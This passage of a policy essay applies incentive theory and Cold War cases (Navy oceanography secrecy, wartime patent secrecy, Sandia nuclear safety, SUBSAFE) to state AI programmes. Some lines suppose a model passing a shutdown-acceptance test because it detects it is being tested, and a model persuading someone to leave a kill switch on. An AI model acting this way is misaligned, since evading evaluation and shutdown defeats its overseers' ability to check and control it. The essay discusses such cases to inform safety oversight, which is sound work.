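Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth 10 and displaces half a unit of other work worth 12 a unit. The best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4. If the extra unit displaces a whole unit of other work, the formula gives 10 − 12 = −2. A negative bonus would penalize good results, and workers could avoid it by doing worse on purpose, so the employer should pay no bonus.

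Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when a job is worthless unless the worker does a task that nobody can measure. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That assumption is plausible for many safety researchers, who often care about the problem they study.

The same reasoning applies to budgets. Suppose a government AI office has ten researchers, and its director divides them between capability and safety research. In either group, the first researcher adds 10 points of public value, the second 9, the third 8, and so on. The best division is five in each group, which adds 40 + 40 = 80 points.

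The legislature, however, sets the budget according to the value it can see. It sees all the value of capability research, because more powerful models get higher test scores, but only 40 per cent of the value of safety research. The first safety researcher therefore earns the office 4 points of credit, no more than the seventh capability researcher. A director who wants the most credit assigns seven people to capability and three to safety.

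| Safety value the legislature sees | Capability researchers | Safety researchers | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 40% | 7 | 3 | 76 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| 40%, with three more staff | 8 | 5 | 92 |

If the legislature sees none of the safety value, the director moves everyone to capability. The office's credit rises from 40 to 55 points while its public value falls from 80 to 55, so the legislature sees an improvement even though the office has become much less useful. In the last row, the office has gained three more researchers because of its visible success. Safety research has as many people as it would in the best division of ten, but a smaller share of the staff. Such growth can hide a shift in priorities, or make up for it, as the Coast Guard's larger budget partly did.

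The Coast Guard does not fit the model neatly. Its rescue work lost hours even though it had one of the agency's clearest performance measures, and port security gained the most hours before anyone had agreed how to measure its results. After the attacks, politicians wanted to see patrols, even if they could not tell what the patrols achieved. An AI programme might likewise gain support for visible activity, such as building large computing centres, before anyone knows whether that activity has produced an advantage over a rival.

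### Remedies for agencies with several goals

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the multitask model to government agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a hard-to-measure goal if it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even when the agency shares Congress's goals and no industry has captured it, because Congress cannot be sure of the agency's motives and so still has to reward what it can measure.

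Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. In 1960 and 1976, Congress required it by law to look after wildlife and recreation as well as timber. The agency kept increasing logging into the 1980s and was slow to gather information about the spotted owl, which lives in old forests. Biber acknowledges that congressional budget committees and President Reagan also pressed for more timber, so measurement was only part of the problem.

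An agency may have little reason to measure its neglected goals better. Good measurements can be expensive. One researcher estimated in the 1980s that tracking a single bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Government agencies also tend to pay less than private employers, so they attract staff by offering a clear mission. Those staff may care less about anything outside that mission.

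Biber considers several remedies, each with its own cost:

- Congress can make the difficult decisions itself, but it delegated them because it lacked the time.
- It can give conflicting goals to separate agencies, as it did with nuclear power, but some goals are too closely connected to separate.
- It can order the agency to find better measures, but staff may resist a change in their mission.
- It can let a second agency comment on decisions. This is cheap, but the first agency can ignore the comments.
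- It can let a second agency block decisions. This is more effective, but it can lead to delays and lawsuits.

Holmstrom and Milgrom support separation for a different reason. They find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting the other tasks. In the AI office, this would mean giving five safety researchers their own budget, which would not depend on the test scores of new models.

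*Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model by Christopher Carrigan, confirms that competing missions can harm an agency's work, but finds that one agency may still do better than two if the tasks require close coordination. Safety researchers need early access to new models and help from the people who build them, and a separate agency might get neither. If Congress did separate safety from development, it would have to give the safety agency a legal right to that access.

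### Differences between the Coast Guard and an AI programme

Cuts to safety research in an AI programme could do more damage than the Coast Guard's loss of hours did, because they could be harder to reverse and harder to notice. A Coast Guard crew on a security patrol can answer a distress call within minutes, but a safety team that breaks up may take years to rebuild. People also notice quickly when a rescue service fails, and fishermen and boat owners can complain to their representatives. If an AI programme stops looking for a dangerous flaw, people outside it may not notice until the flaw causes an accident.

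Some AI safety research also serves security. Biber calls two goals complements if work on one makes the other easier, as when security patrols brought boats closer to people in distress. Testing whether a model can help hackers or weapons makers is useful to a security agency, so this testing might gain staff after a merger. Alignment research would benefit less unless officials saw misaligned models as a security threat too.

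The Department of Homeland Security was also not racing a rival to build a technology. It faced a new and real threat, and moving some boats from fisheries to ports may have been the right decision. Congress made much of that decision openly, so most of the shift does not count as mission drift. A closer comparison would be a research programme in which the military pays the scientists and decides what they may publish.

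## Military funding and secrecy in Cold War science

During the Cold War, the US Navy was the main funder of American ocean research and classified much of the data. Many of the researchers worked at civilian institutions, such as the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Their experience helps test two worries about state AI programmes: that a state preparing for conflict will change which questions researchers ask, and that secrecy will protect their mistakes from criticism.

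### What the Navy wanted from oceanographers

The Navy needed to know the shape of the seafloor and how sound travels through water, because submarines use sound to find each other. *Science on a Mission*, by the historian Naomi Oreskes (2020), examines how these needs changed oceanography. Some of the effects were good. Sonar works badly near the thermocline, a layer where the water temperature changes quickly with depth, so the Navy paid scientists to study it. Their work led to an important model of how water circulates in the deep ocean, a subject almost everyone else had ignored. The Navy also paid for *Alvin*, a small submarine intended for underwater warfare and rescue. Deep-sea research that the Navy supported for its own purposes later led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the seafloor.

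Marine biology did much worse. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin* to study giant squid, but sea life was not a priority for the Navy, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. One rejected proposal is weak evidence, since every funder turns down good ideas. More seriously, scientists had little reason to study whether the Navy's own technology harmed marine animals. Hardly anyone did this work, which was the closest thing oceanography had to safety research.

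Oceanographers later wanted to track climate change by sending sound across oceans, because sound travels faster in warmer water. The public and politicians insisted that they first find out whether the noise would hurt marine mammals, but the oceanographers had little earlier research to draw on.

Woods Hole may be a case of mission drift. Its founders had committed it to basic science, but some of its scientists rebelled because they thought the Navy had too much influence over its priorities and was drawing it towards applied work. Other oceanographers of the period remember the Navy's research office choosing good scientists and letting them pick their own questions. Both accounts could be true, because a funder can change a field by choosing which scientists to fund, even if it never tells them what to study.

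Scientists' memories are poor evidence of whether military funding changed their research. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, cite Oreskes's finding that oceanographers "painted their projects white", later describing work with a military purpose as if curiosity alone had motivated it. Some may have deceived themselves, and others shared the Navy's anti-communism so fully that its priorities seemed natural. Researchers in a state AI laboratory might likewise sincerely report that nobody had interfered with their work, even if the government's priorities had shaped it.

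### Harry Hess and the spreading seafloor

Oreskes's boldest claim is that naval secrecy delayed plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of rigid plates that move. Around 1960, the Princeton geologist Harry Hess proposed one of its main ideas, seafloor spreading, in which new crust forms along mid-ocean ridges and moves outwards.

Hess had been working on similar ideas in 1938. During the Second World War he commanded a transport ship in the Pacific and kept its sonar running on every voyage, according to the Linda Hall Library. The recordings revealed flat-topped undersea mountains. After the war the Navy kept its depth measurements classified, and researchers could not share them with colleagues who lacked a security clearance. Scientists called this "the Navy's Iron Curtain", according to *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*, a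 Live Science report on a talk by Oreskes. She argued that Hess's work in the 1960s was nearly identical to his work in 1938, which suggests that he received no new data in between.

Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen of Columbia University drew the first comprehensive map of an ocean basin, the North Atlantic. *Extending modern cartography to the ocean depths* (Doel, Levin and Marker, 2006) describes how military patrons supported the project. Tharp explains in the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Marie Tharp Biography* that she turned thousands of depth readings into six profiles of the Atlantic floor. In each one, she noticed a V-shaped notch at the top of the central ridge. It looked like a valley where the crust was splitting apart. Heezen dismissed this as "girl talk" because it supported the unpopular theory that continents drift.

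An assistant was plotting undersea earthquakes for a separate project on where to lay telephone cables. Heezen had insisted that both maps use the same scale. When the team laid one over the other on a light table, the earthquakes lined up inside Tharp's valley. In mid-1953, about eight months after Tharp had drawn the profiles, Heezen accepted that the valley was real.

The Navy classified detailed contour maps of the seafloor, so Tharp and Heezen instead published sketches of how it might look from a low-flying plane with the water drained away. Readers could see the ridge but could not recover or check the depths behind the drawing. Unexpectedly, the sketches also helped people who could not read a contour map, who understood them at once. When Heezen presented the worldwide system of ridges at Princeton in 1957, Hess told him that he had "shaken the foundations of geology".

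Secrecy clearly made this work harder, but it was only one of several obstacles. In a 2025 lecture, Oreskes argued that secrecy had delayed the theory by three decades. Milsom pointed out in reply that much of the essential evidence did not exist in the 1930s. Tharp's account adds neglect and disbelief to the list of obstacles.

| Evidence for plate tectonics | When scientists obtained it | What held it back |
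|---|---|---|
| A rugged ridge in the South Atlantic | A German expedition measured it in 1925–27 | Scientists studied the expedition's data on currents and left the depth readings unanalysed |
| A valley along the North Atlantic ridge | Tharp's profiles, 1952 | Heezen's disbelief, then limits on publishing contour maps |
| Deep earthquakes near ocean trenches | Before the war, and again in 1949 | Too few reliable seismographs until the 1960s |
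| Magnetic stripes in the seafloor | 1950s | The instruments did not exist before the war |

Governments also helped to produce some of this evidence. They built the seismograph network of the 1960s largely to detect nuclear tests.

Hess fits Oreskes's argument poorly. He stayed close to the Navy and eventually became a rear admiral, according to *Harry Hammond Hess* (James, 1973). The Linda Hall Library notes that he studied depth soundings throughout the 1950s, which seems inconsistent with the claim that he had nothing new to work with. Secrecy would have done more harm to geologists without his connections, and nobody can say which of them might have had the idea first. Secrecy probably delayed the field by some years, but three decades is too many, because releasing Navy files in 1940 could not have supplied the magnetic evidence.

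### The dispute over physics

Military money transformed physics even more than oceanography. *Behind Quantum Electronics*, a 1987 article by the historian Paul Forman, traced where American physicists got their funding. David Kaiser (2020) summarised the figures in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years that began just before the Second World War. In 1949, defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, provided 96 per cent of it. Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 per cent.

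Forman argued that this money redirected physics towards techniques the military could use, while physicists went on believing they chose their own problems. His main example was the lasers and related devices of quantum electronics. Stuart Leslie largely agreed with him in a 1993 study of MIT and Stanford, which *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) discusses.

In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles replied that the military could not have diverted physicists from an undistorted physics, because none existed. Physicists have always had patrons, he argued, and physics is whatever physicists do with the support they get. He also found that the field flourished and became more diverse. Defence agencies paid for electronics with obvious military uses, but also for high-energy particle physics, which was much less directly related to national security.

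The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what physicists would have done with the same money from a civilian source. Civilian sources might also have given them far less. If a branch's share of physics funding fell from 20 per cent to 4 per cent while the total grew 25-fold, it would still have five times as much money as before. Forman could fairly reply that talented people are scarcer than money, and that the best students go where the field is growing.

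Nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the behaviour of the material it passes through, offers evidence for both sides of the debate over military funding. The historian Benjamin Wilson traced its origins to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers, according to Physics Today. Its founders moved easily between secret work for government contractors and open research at universities. The military purpose determined where they began, but they created a field that other scientists could use.

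Kevles's reply is strong for physics but would be weaker for AI safety research, because a safety programme has an agreed purpose to drift from and physics does not. If most of the programme's staff ended up improving targeting software, it would have drifted even if their computer science was excellent.

### How secrecy lets mistakes survive

Suppose a secret AI laboratory tests whether its new model will accept being switched off. The model passes every time, but the test is flawed because the model can detect from small details that it is being tested.

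In open research, many people could notice a flaw. If each of twenty readers independently has a 20 per cent chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one will is 99 per cent. A secret laboratory might have only three people with the right clearance and knowledge, which lowers the chance to 49 per cent.

Clearing more people may not help much if they all think alike. Suppose half of such flaws depend on an assumption that everyone in the programme shares and never questions. Twenty insiders would then find a flaw only 49 per cent of the time, no better than three independent readers. Clearance rules make this worse by excluding whole groups. The Navy, for example, cleared only US citizens.

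The next safeguard is replication, in which another team repeats the work or tests the claim in a different way. Tharp's valley became convincing when earthquake records from an unrelated project matched it. The comparison was possible because both sets of data were in the same room. In a programme that keeps teams from seeing each other's work, the people with the second set of data may not know the first exists.

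If nobody repeats the shutdown test, the mistake can spread as other teams in the programme use the test on their own models. Each new pass then looks like further evidence that the method works. Published work can contain errors too, but outsiders have a chance to correct them. Tharp and Heezen's 1964 map of the Indian Ocean missed a point where three ridges meet, and they corrected the map when new data revealed the mistake.

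Officials who fund a secret AI laboratory may have to rely on people in the programme to tell them whether its model is safe, because nobody else knows enough to answer. Some of those people would lose money or status if the programme stopped. Advisers can have such interests even without secrecy. Oreskes describes a senior administrator at Woods Hole who promoted burying nuclear waste in the seabed and dismissed evidence that it might be unsafe. Success would probably have brought his research more government money, though he may just have been stubborn. Other scientists could dispute his advice, but a sponsor of secret work may never learn that there is a dispute. The sponsor can also hide bad news from everyone else, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it withheld its updated study of reactor accidents.

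Secrecy can therefore leave questions "not merely unanswered but also unaddressed", in Oreskes's words. This harm is the hardest to measure, because a question nobody asks leaves no record. One study of wartime patents comes closer than most to measuring it.

### Patents under secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications. The orders covered radar, synthetic rubber, codes and much else. An inventor who broke an order could go to prison for two years, and there was no appeal.

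Secrecy was easier to impose than to remove. Reviewers from four agencies looked at each sensitive application, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order, but all four had to agree to lift it early. One official at the time described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. Most orders lasted until November 30, 1945, when the government cancelled nearly all of them at once.

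The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass cancellation to study the effects of secrecy. He identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979, and left out those from the Manhattan Project. To measure later invention, he counted how often later patents cited the ones in his sample. Patent examiners added most citations in that period to identify closely related inventions, so a citation suggests that someone had worked on something similar.

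Gross compared secret patents with each other, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison with open patents would have been misleading. The length of secrecy varied, from perhaps five years for an invention from 1940 to a few months for one from 1945. He measured each secret patent against open patents of the same type and year to account for changes in technology.

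Across the whole sample, longer secrecy made no clear difference to whether later patents cited an invention. But Gross did find a difference among companies and inventors without contracts with the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap was concentrated in inventions that followed three or four years later, then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, but the original ideas were not permanently lost.

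Several other results point the same way:

- Inventors with many secret patents became less likely to patent in the same field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts.
- New technical words from long-secret patents appeared less often in the titles of later patents.
- Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about 10 per cent of those from patents that officials had not reviewed. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

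Secrecy also kept ideas from spreading. New words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

The study measures how much people invented, not how many mistakes they made, so it cannot show that secret research was less reliable. Some firms may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Still, it is stronger evidence than the story of Hess because it covers thousands of inventions and compares long periods of secrecy with short ones.

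The harm from secrecy did not appear among government contractors, which is especially relevant to AI. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners, and they had a customer for their work. Either advantage might explain the difference. If sharing was the reason, a large enough group of cleared researchers can keep building on secret work, while people outside the group fall behind. After a government takeover, university researchers and small safety organisations would probably be outside it.

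### When secrecy is justified

Some findings would help attackers more than honest researchers. One wartime patent reviewer used two tests, asking first whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and second whether the application could be useful to the enemy. An AI safety team could apply the second test to a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, or to a model's instructions for making a biological weapon. The team can report that the safeguards failed, and roughly how often, without publishing the method.

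The case for secrecy weakens with time, but secrecy often continues anyway. American officials first justified nuclear secrecy as a way to keep the bomb from Nazi Germany, as the activist magazine Science for the People notes in a review of a history by Alex Wellerstein, but the secrecy continued long after Germany's defeat. In 1985 the Navy launched Geosat, a satellite whose measurements of the sea surface revealed the shape of the seafloor below. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabed Exposed in Unparalleled Detail*, pressure to release Geosat's classified data grew after the 1991 launch of ERS-1, a satellite that could collect similar data openly. The data were released in 1995. NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, credited a task force that Al Gore had started as a senator to find secret data that would be more valuable to science and the civilian economy if made public.

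A fixed expiry date would help limit secrecy in government AI development. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 limited each patent secrecy order to one year unless an agency renewed it, and gave inventors a way to appeal. The Patent Office later issued orders less often, on only about one in 5,000 applications between 2005 and 2015, though peace probably explains much of the decline.

When details must stay secret, experts with security clearances can sometimes replace open reviewers. This worked for the Los Alamos calculation on the narrow question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Classified review is much less reliable when a field is young and experts disagree about its methods, as in AI alignment, because an agency can then choose reviewers who already share its assumptions.

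The reviewers also need independence. They should see the raw results, not a summary by the team they are judging, and their pay and careers should not depend on the programme. They should be able to send a dissent to someone above its director, such as a congressional committee. Publishing the questions they examined and their conclusions, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders notice questions they had missed. Outside scrutiny is already weaker in the United States, where the government's AI testing centre has halted its public evaluations.

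Oceanographers tried a similar compromise when they "degraded" classified maps, blurring the details so that colleagues without clearance could see the overall shape. Those colleagues could make out a mountain range but could not have found an error in a single depth reading, and a safety case for an AI model can depend on details that small.

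## Nuclear weapon safety and the US Navy's submarine programme

During the Cold War, American engineers made it very unlikely that a bomb in a burning aircraft would cause a nuclear explosion, and the US Navy almost stopped losing submarines in accidents. Both efforts took place inside secretive military programmes competing with the Soviet Union, and they are the strongest historical evidence against the worry that such programmes neglect safety. But the engineers who made new bombs safer then spent 16 years trying to get the older ones fixed or withdrawn.

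### Numerical limits on accidental explosions

By the early 1960s the main American nuclear weapons had their plutonium sealed inside a shell of ordinary high explosive. The shell has to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides to set off a nuclear explosion. In a crash or fire, the explosive is more likely to detonate from a single point and squeeze the plutonium unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if this produces almost no nuclear yield.

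In April 1968 the Pentagon set an exact standard for this. If the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The wording appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell. Designers had to meet the standard through the basic design of the explosive and plutonium, without relying on an added safety device.

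The new wording also ruled out an argument described in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). Suppose a weapon has a weak spot where a detonation has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield, and an accident has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off the explosive at that spot. A designer could multiply the two and report a risk of one in a million. Under the 1968 standard, the designer has to assume that the detonation has already started at the worst point.

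Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), issued criteria in March 1968 that set limits for a different danger, a faulty component sending the firing signal. Weapons already had to meet a limit of one in a million, but until Walske's criteria nobody had specified whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would give the country a one in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion.

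| Situation before launch | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | One in a billion for each warhead over its lifetime |
| A fire, crash or other abnormal event | One in a million for each warhead in each accident |

Across 10,000 warheads, the limit for normal conditions allows a total chance of one in 100,000. If 100 of those warheads were in accidents, the second limit would add another one in 10,000.

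Accidents had made the danger hard to dismiss. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. According to declassified reports described by the National Security Archive (2022), a switch in the "safe" position prevented a detonation. In January 1966 a B-52 and a refuelling aircraft crashed near Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, destroying four more bombs and contaminating the sea ice. None of these ten bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but ten is far too few to confirm odds of one in a million.

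The accidents do not fully explain the standards. Walske's discussions with weapon designers began in 1967, before the Thule accident, and officials had been asking what risk was acceptable since at least 1957, when Sandia produced a report discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*. Walske also told the AEC that he did not expect the new limits to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop, so adopting them was only a weak test of whether the military would give up anything for safety.

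### Strong links and weak links

Engineers could not burn a million bombs to see whether one exploded, so Sandia, the laboratory that designed the electrical systems of American nuclear weapons, had to find another method.

Sandia was at first reluctant to focus on nuclear safety. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, a staff member in California, wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that far more people worked on whether weapons would go off when intended than on whether they would go off by accident. Managers recalled the copies and kept only one on file. But in February 1968 a vice president, Jack Howard, included Brumleve in what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. That July, Sandia created a nuclear safety department with Stevens in charge.

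The department first learned that it could not predict all the ways a circuit might fail. Its staff used a computer to analyse the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches like those in early weapons, and found more possible paths to failure than they could examine. Tests from 1969 to 1972 showed that the plastic around electrical parts chars in a fire and starts to conduct electricity, so a fire could connect circuits that the designer had kept apart.

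Sandia's solution was to rely on a few simple parts whose behaviour engineers could predict even if everything around them failed:

- A barrier called an exclusion region surrounds the parts that fire the weapon and keeps out stray electricity.
- Two switches, called strong links, are the only way for power to get through the barrier. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of the weapon's flight.
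- A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do, so a fire disables the weapon before it can defeat the switches.

The Drell panel reported that one strong link has a failure rate below one in 1,000 at keeping out unintended power. Two independent links therefore have a combined failure rate below one in a million, which meets Walske's limit for accidents. But if one in ten of the faults that defeat the first link also defeated the second, the combined rate would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. This is a good reason to make the links respond to entirely different signals.

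Even so, the panel warned that nobody can confirm odds of one in a million for every possible accident. In the late 1980s, three-dimensional computer calculations showed that older two-dimensional ones had sometimes been misleading and that some warheads were more dangerous than their designers had believed. Rigorous secret work had still been partly wrong, although the weapons laboratories found the error themselves.

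The early research strongly influenced new weapons. When the charring tests revealed a fault in the W72, a warhead for the Walleye bomb, Sandia urged the AEC to stop production and recall the handful already made. The AEC did so, and engineers added fuses. A later review of an anti-missile system found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of its Sprint missiles. Engineers corrected the circuits, and the Army had to leave each warhead disconnected until just before the missile went into its silo. These decisions delayed or complicated weapons meant for use against the Soviet Union, which is evidence against the idea that rivalry always takes priority over safety.

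### Locks against unauthorised use

Sandia also worked on coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States was stationing weapons in allied countries, and officials feared that someone might seize or misuse them. The locks met resistance because they could delay a legitimate launch. Stevens recalls that Marv Gustavson, a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, could not get clearance for an official tour of NATO sites because he kept arguing for more advanced controls.

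An outside reviewer could sometimes overcome such resistance. A safety study of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could make it fly by tampering with its launch circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay of the AEC considered them inadequate and Walske agreed. According to the National Security Archive, the Navy then had to make changes costing millions of dollars. But in 1990 a submarine crew could still physically launch its missiles without a code from outside.

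### The campaign to fix the older bombs

In 1973 Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development and reviewed the bombs already in service. He concluded that the bombs carried on aircraft were a serious risk because engineers had designed them before understanding how fire affects circuits. He proposed adding the new safety system to four types of bomb.

The first opposition came from inside Sandia, where two vice presidents argued at a meeting in February 1974 that the proposal would imply that the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Their view prevailed. The AEC had shown a similar concern for its reputation when it withheld its updated study of reactor accidents, although Sandia's managers were hiding a weakness from their own customer.

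Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the AEC in November anyway. His letter, reproduced in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, had the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Fowler recommended retiring or modifying seven types of weapon and replacing four others. Until then, he wanted aircraft to carry these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

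Officials responded mainly by asking for more studies. Sandia's Burned Board briefing showed visitors burnt circuit boards and other damaged parts, and about 5,000 people had seen it by 1990. Two of the most important early visitors, one from the Pentagon and one from the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, reacted angrily. The new safety system entered service in 1977, but only in new bombs. In 1985, a presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had not begun modifying older weapons until 1984.

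The longest dispute was over the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried while waiting on runways, ready to take off. A fire during an engine-start drill could have scattered its plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion. Peurifoy wrote to the Energy Department in February 1988 asking for a meeting with senior officials and got no reply. A year later Sandia's president softened another letter, addressed it to a less senior official than his staff had suggested, and also got no reply.

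The obstruction ended partly by chance. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn was about to meet the new energy secretary and offered to raise the matter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told senators in May 1990 that all American nuclear weapons were safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim at the same hearing. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that the scientists unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers, apparently to the surprise of the Energy and Defense departments. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the missiles in June. A classified study confirmed the danger in July, and he made the removal permanent in December.

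Stevens was Peurifoy's ally, so his account of their opponents should be treated with some caution, but the Drell panel supports him on the main point. It found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade, and that at the start of 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system. The panel attributed this to Cold War programmes that had put military performance and the production of new weapons first, and to official policy, which required only as much safety as was "consistent with operational requirements".

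The Navy's Trident II missile is an example of this conflict. In 1983 its designers chose a conventional explosive for the W88 warhead instead of an insensitive one. Insensitive explosive is much less likely to detonate in an accident, but it has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound. With it, the Navy could have kept the missile's full range by carrying seven warheads instead of eight. The designers thought the safety benefit was too small to justify the loss, since submarine bases are isolated. By 1990 the panel was less sure and wanted a full review. It also noted that the Navy could avoid much of the danger by loading the missile before attaching the warheads.

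The panel proposed that teams of critics look for flaws in each weapon. The teams would exclude anyone who had worked on the weapon's design, and could take disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also wanted designers to have to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than critics having to prove that it was dangerous.

Much of the remaining improvement in safety came with the end of the Cold War. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, found that retiring weapons had helped to resolve most of the panel's concerns. Excellent safety research had been done during the competition with the Soviet Union, but the competition had also given officials a reason to keep older weapons that failed their own standards.

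### Submarines after the loss of USS *Thresher*

The Navy acted much faster after the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States. The sinking killed 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians. The Navy never learned the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the most likely sequence. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Seawater short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks to rise, but ice probably blocked the pipes.

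The *Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of the kind that probably failed. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested only 145 of them with ultrasound, because testing was not allowed to delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 bad joints may have gone to sea.

Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) gives SUBSAFE's aim as "maximum reasonable assurance". This is less precise than Walske's odds, but the evidence that the Navy demands for each part makes the standard precise.

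Inspectors check the design, materials, workmanship and tests of every critical system. Workers must sign records of what they did. The Navy cannot certify a part without those records, even if the work was good. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the repair and restore its certification.

Three separate offices take part in the decision to let a submarine sail:

- The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and gathers the evidence.
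- The technical authority sets the engineering requirements and alone can approve an exception.
- The safety and quality office audits the work.

The manager cannot present a submarine for certification until the other two have approved the evidence. A senior officer then confirms that all three agree and settles any dissent before the submarine can begin sea trials. A second review follows the trials. For new submarines, the senior officer also heads the programme that builds them, so SUBSAFE's independence depends on the two offices that can withhold approval.

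Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one. That was USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, reports that no certified submarine sank in its first 50 years. SUBSAFE probably does not account for the whole improvement, because the earlier average includes primitive submarines from the First World War. Sullivan also thinks that certification would not have saved the *Scorpion*.

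SUBSAFE itself had begun to drift by the mid-1980s, after two decades without losing a certified submarine. The Navy ordered a review in 1984, without waiting for another sinking, and reviewers found that staff had grown complacent and had begun to treat requirements as goals. In 1985 the Navy made the safety office independent. Staff now train every year with a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. This is one of the clearest cases of a military organisation catching and reversing a decline in its own safety work, although the account comes from an admiral responsible for the programme.

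### Whether AI has the same advantages

Both programmes gained urgency from accidents nobody could deny. AI has had warnings too, but their meaning is easier to dispute, as the argument over Fable 5's safeguards showed. Waiting for a clearer disaster would be reckless, because the first one might be much worse than the loss of a submarine. The Goldsboro bomb suggests that a near miss can create enough urgency if investigators can reconstruct which safeguards failed. AI companies would need to keep records detailed enough for such a reconstruction and let outsiders examine them.

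Alignment also has no measurable threshold equivalent to the limit of four pounds of TNT on a weapon's accidental nuclear yield. Developers can measure how often a safeguard blocks a known attack, but attackers, unlike an accidental fire, deliberately search for requests that get through. Unlike a switch in a weapon, a capable model can also often recognise when it is being tested.

Sandia's design method may be more useful for AI than its numbers. Engineers could surround an unpredictable model with a few simple barriers, such as a physical switch that cuts its network connection. Such a switch would be less reliable than a strong link if the model could persuade someone to leave it on.

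No US government office has to approve every powerful AI model before its release, the way the Navy's technical and safety offices must approve a submarine. The September 2026 accord leaves routine checks to the companies and the auditors they hire.

The Navy was also building for crews who would die if its engineers were wrong, and its designers and senior managers often join a submarine's sea trials. Bomber crews were in danger too, but so were people living near their bases, who had no say. The commanders who did have a say wanted weapons ready to fly. This difference may help explain why submarine safety improved much faster. A global catastrophe would harm AI developers too, but smaller failures would mostly harm outsiders.

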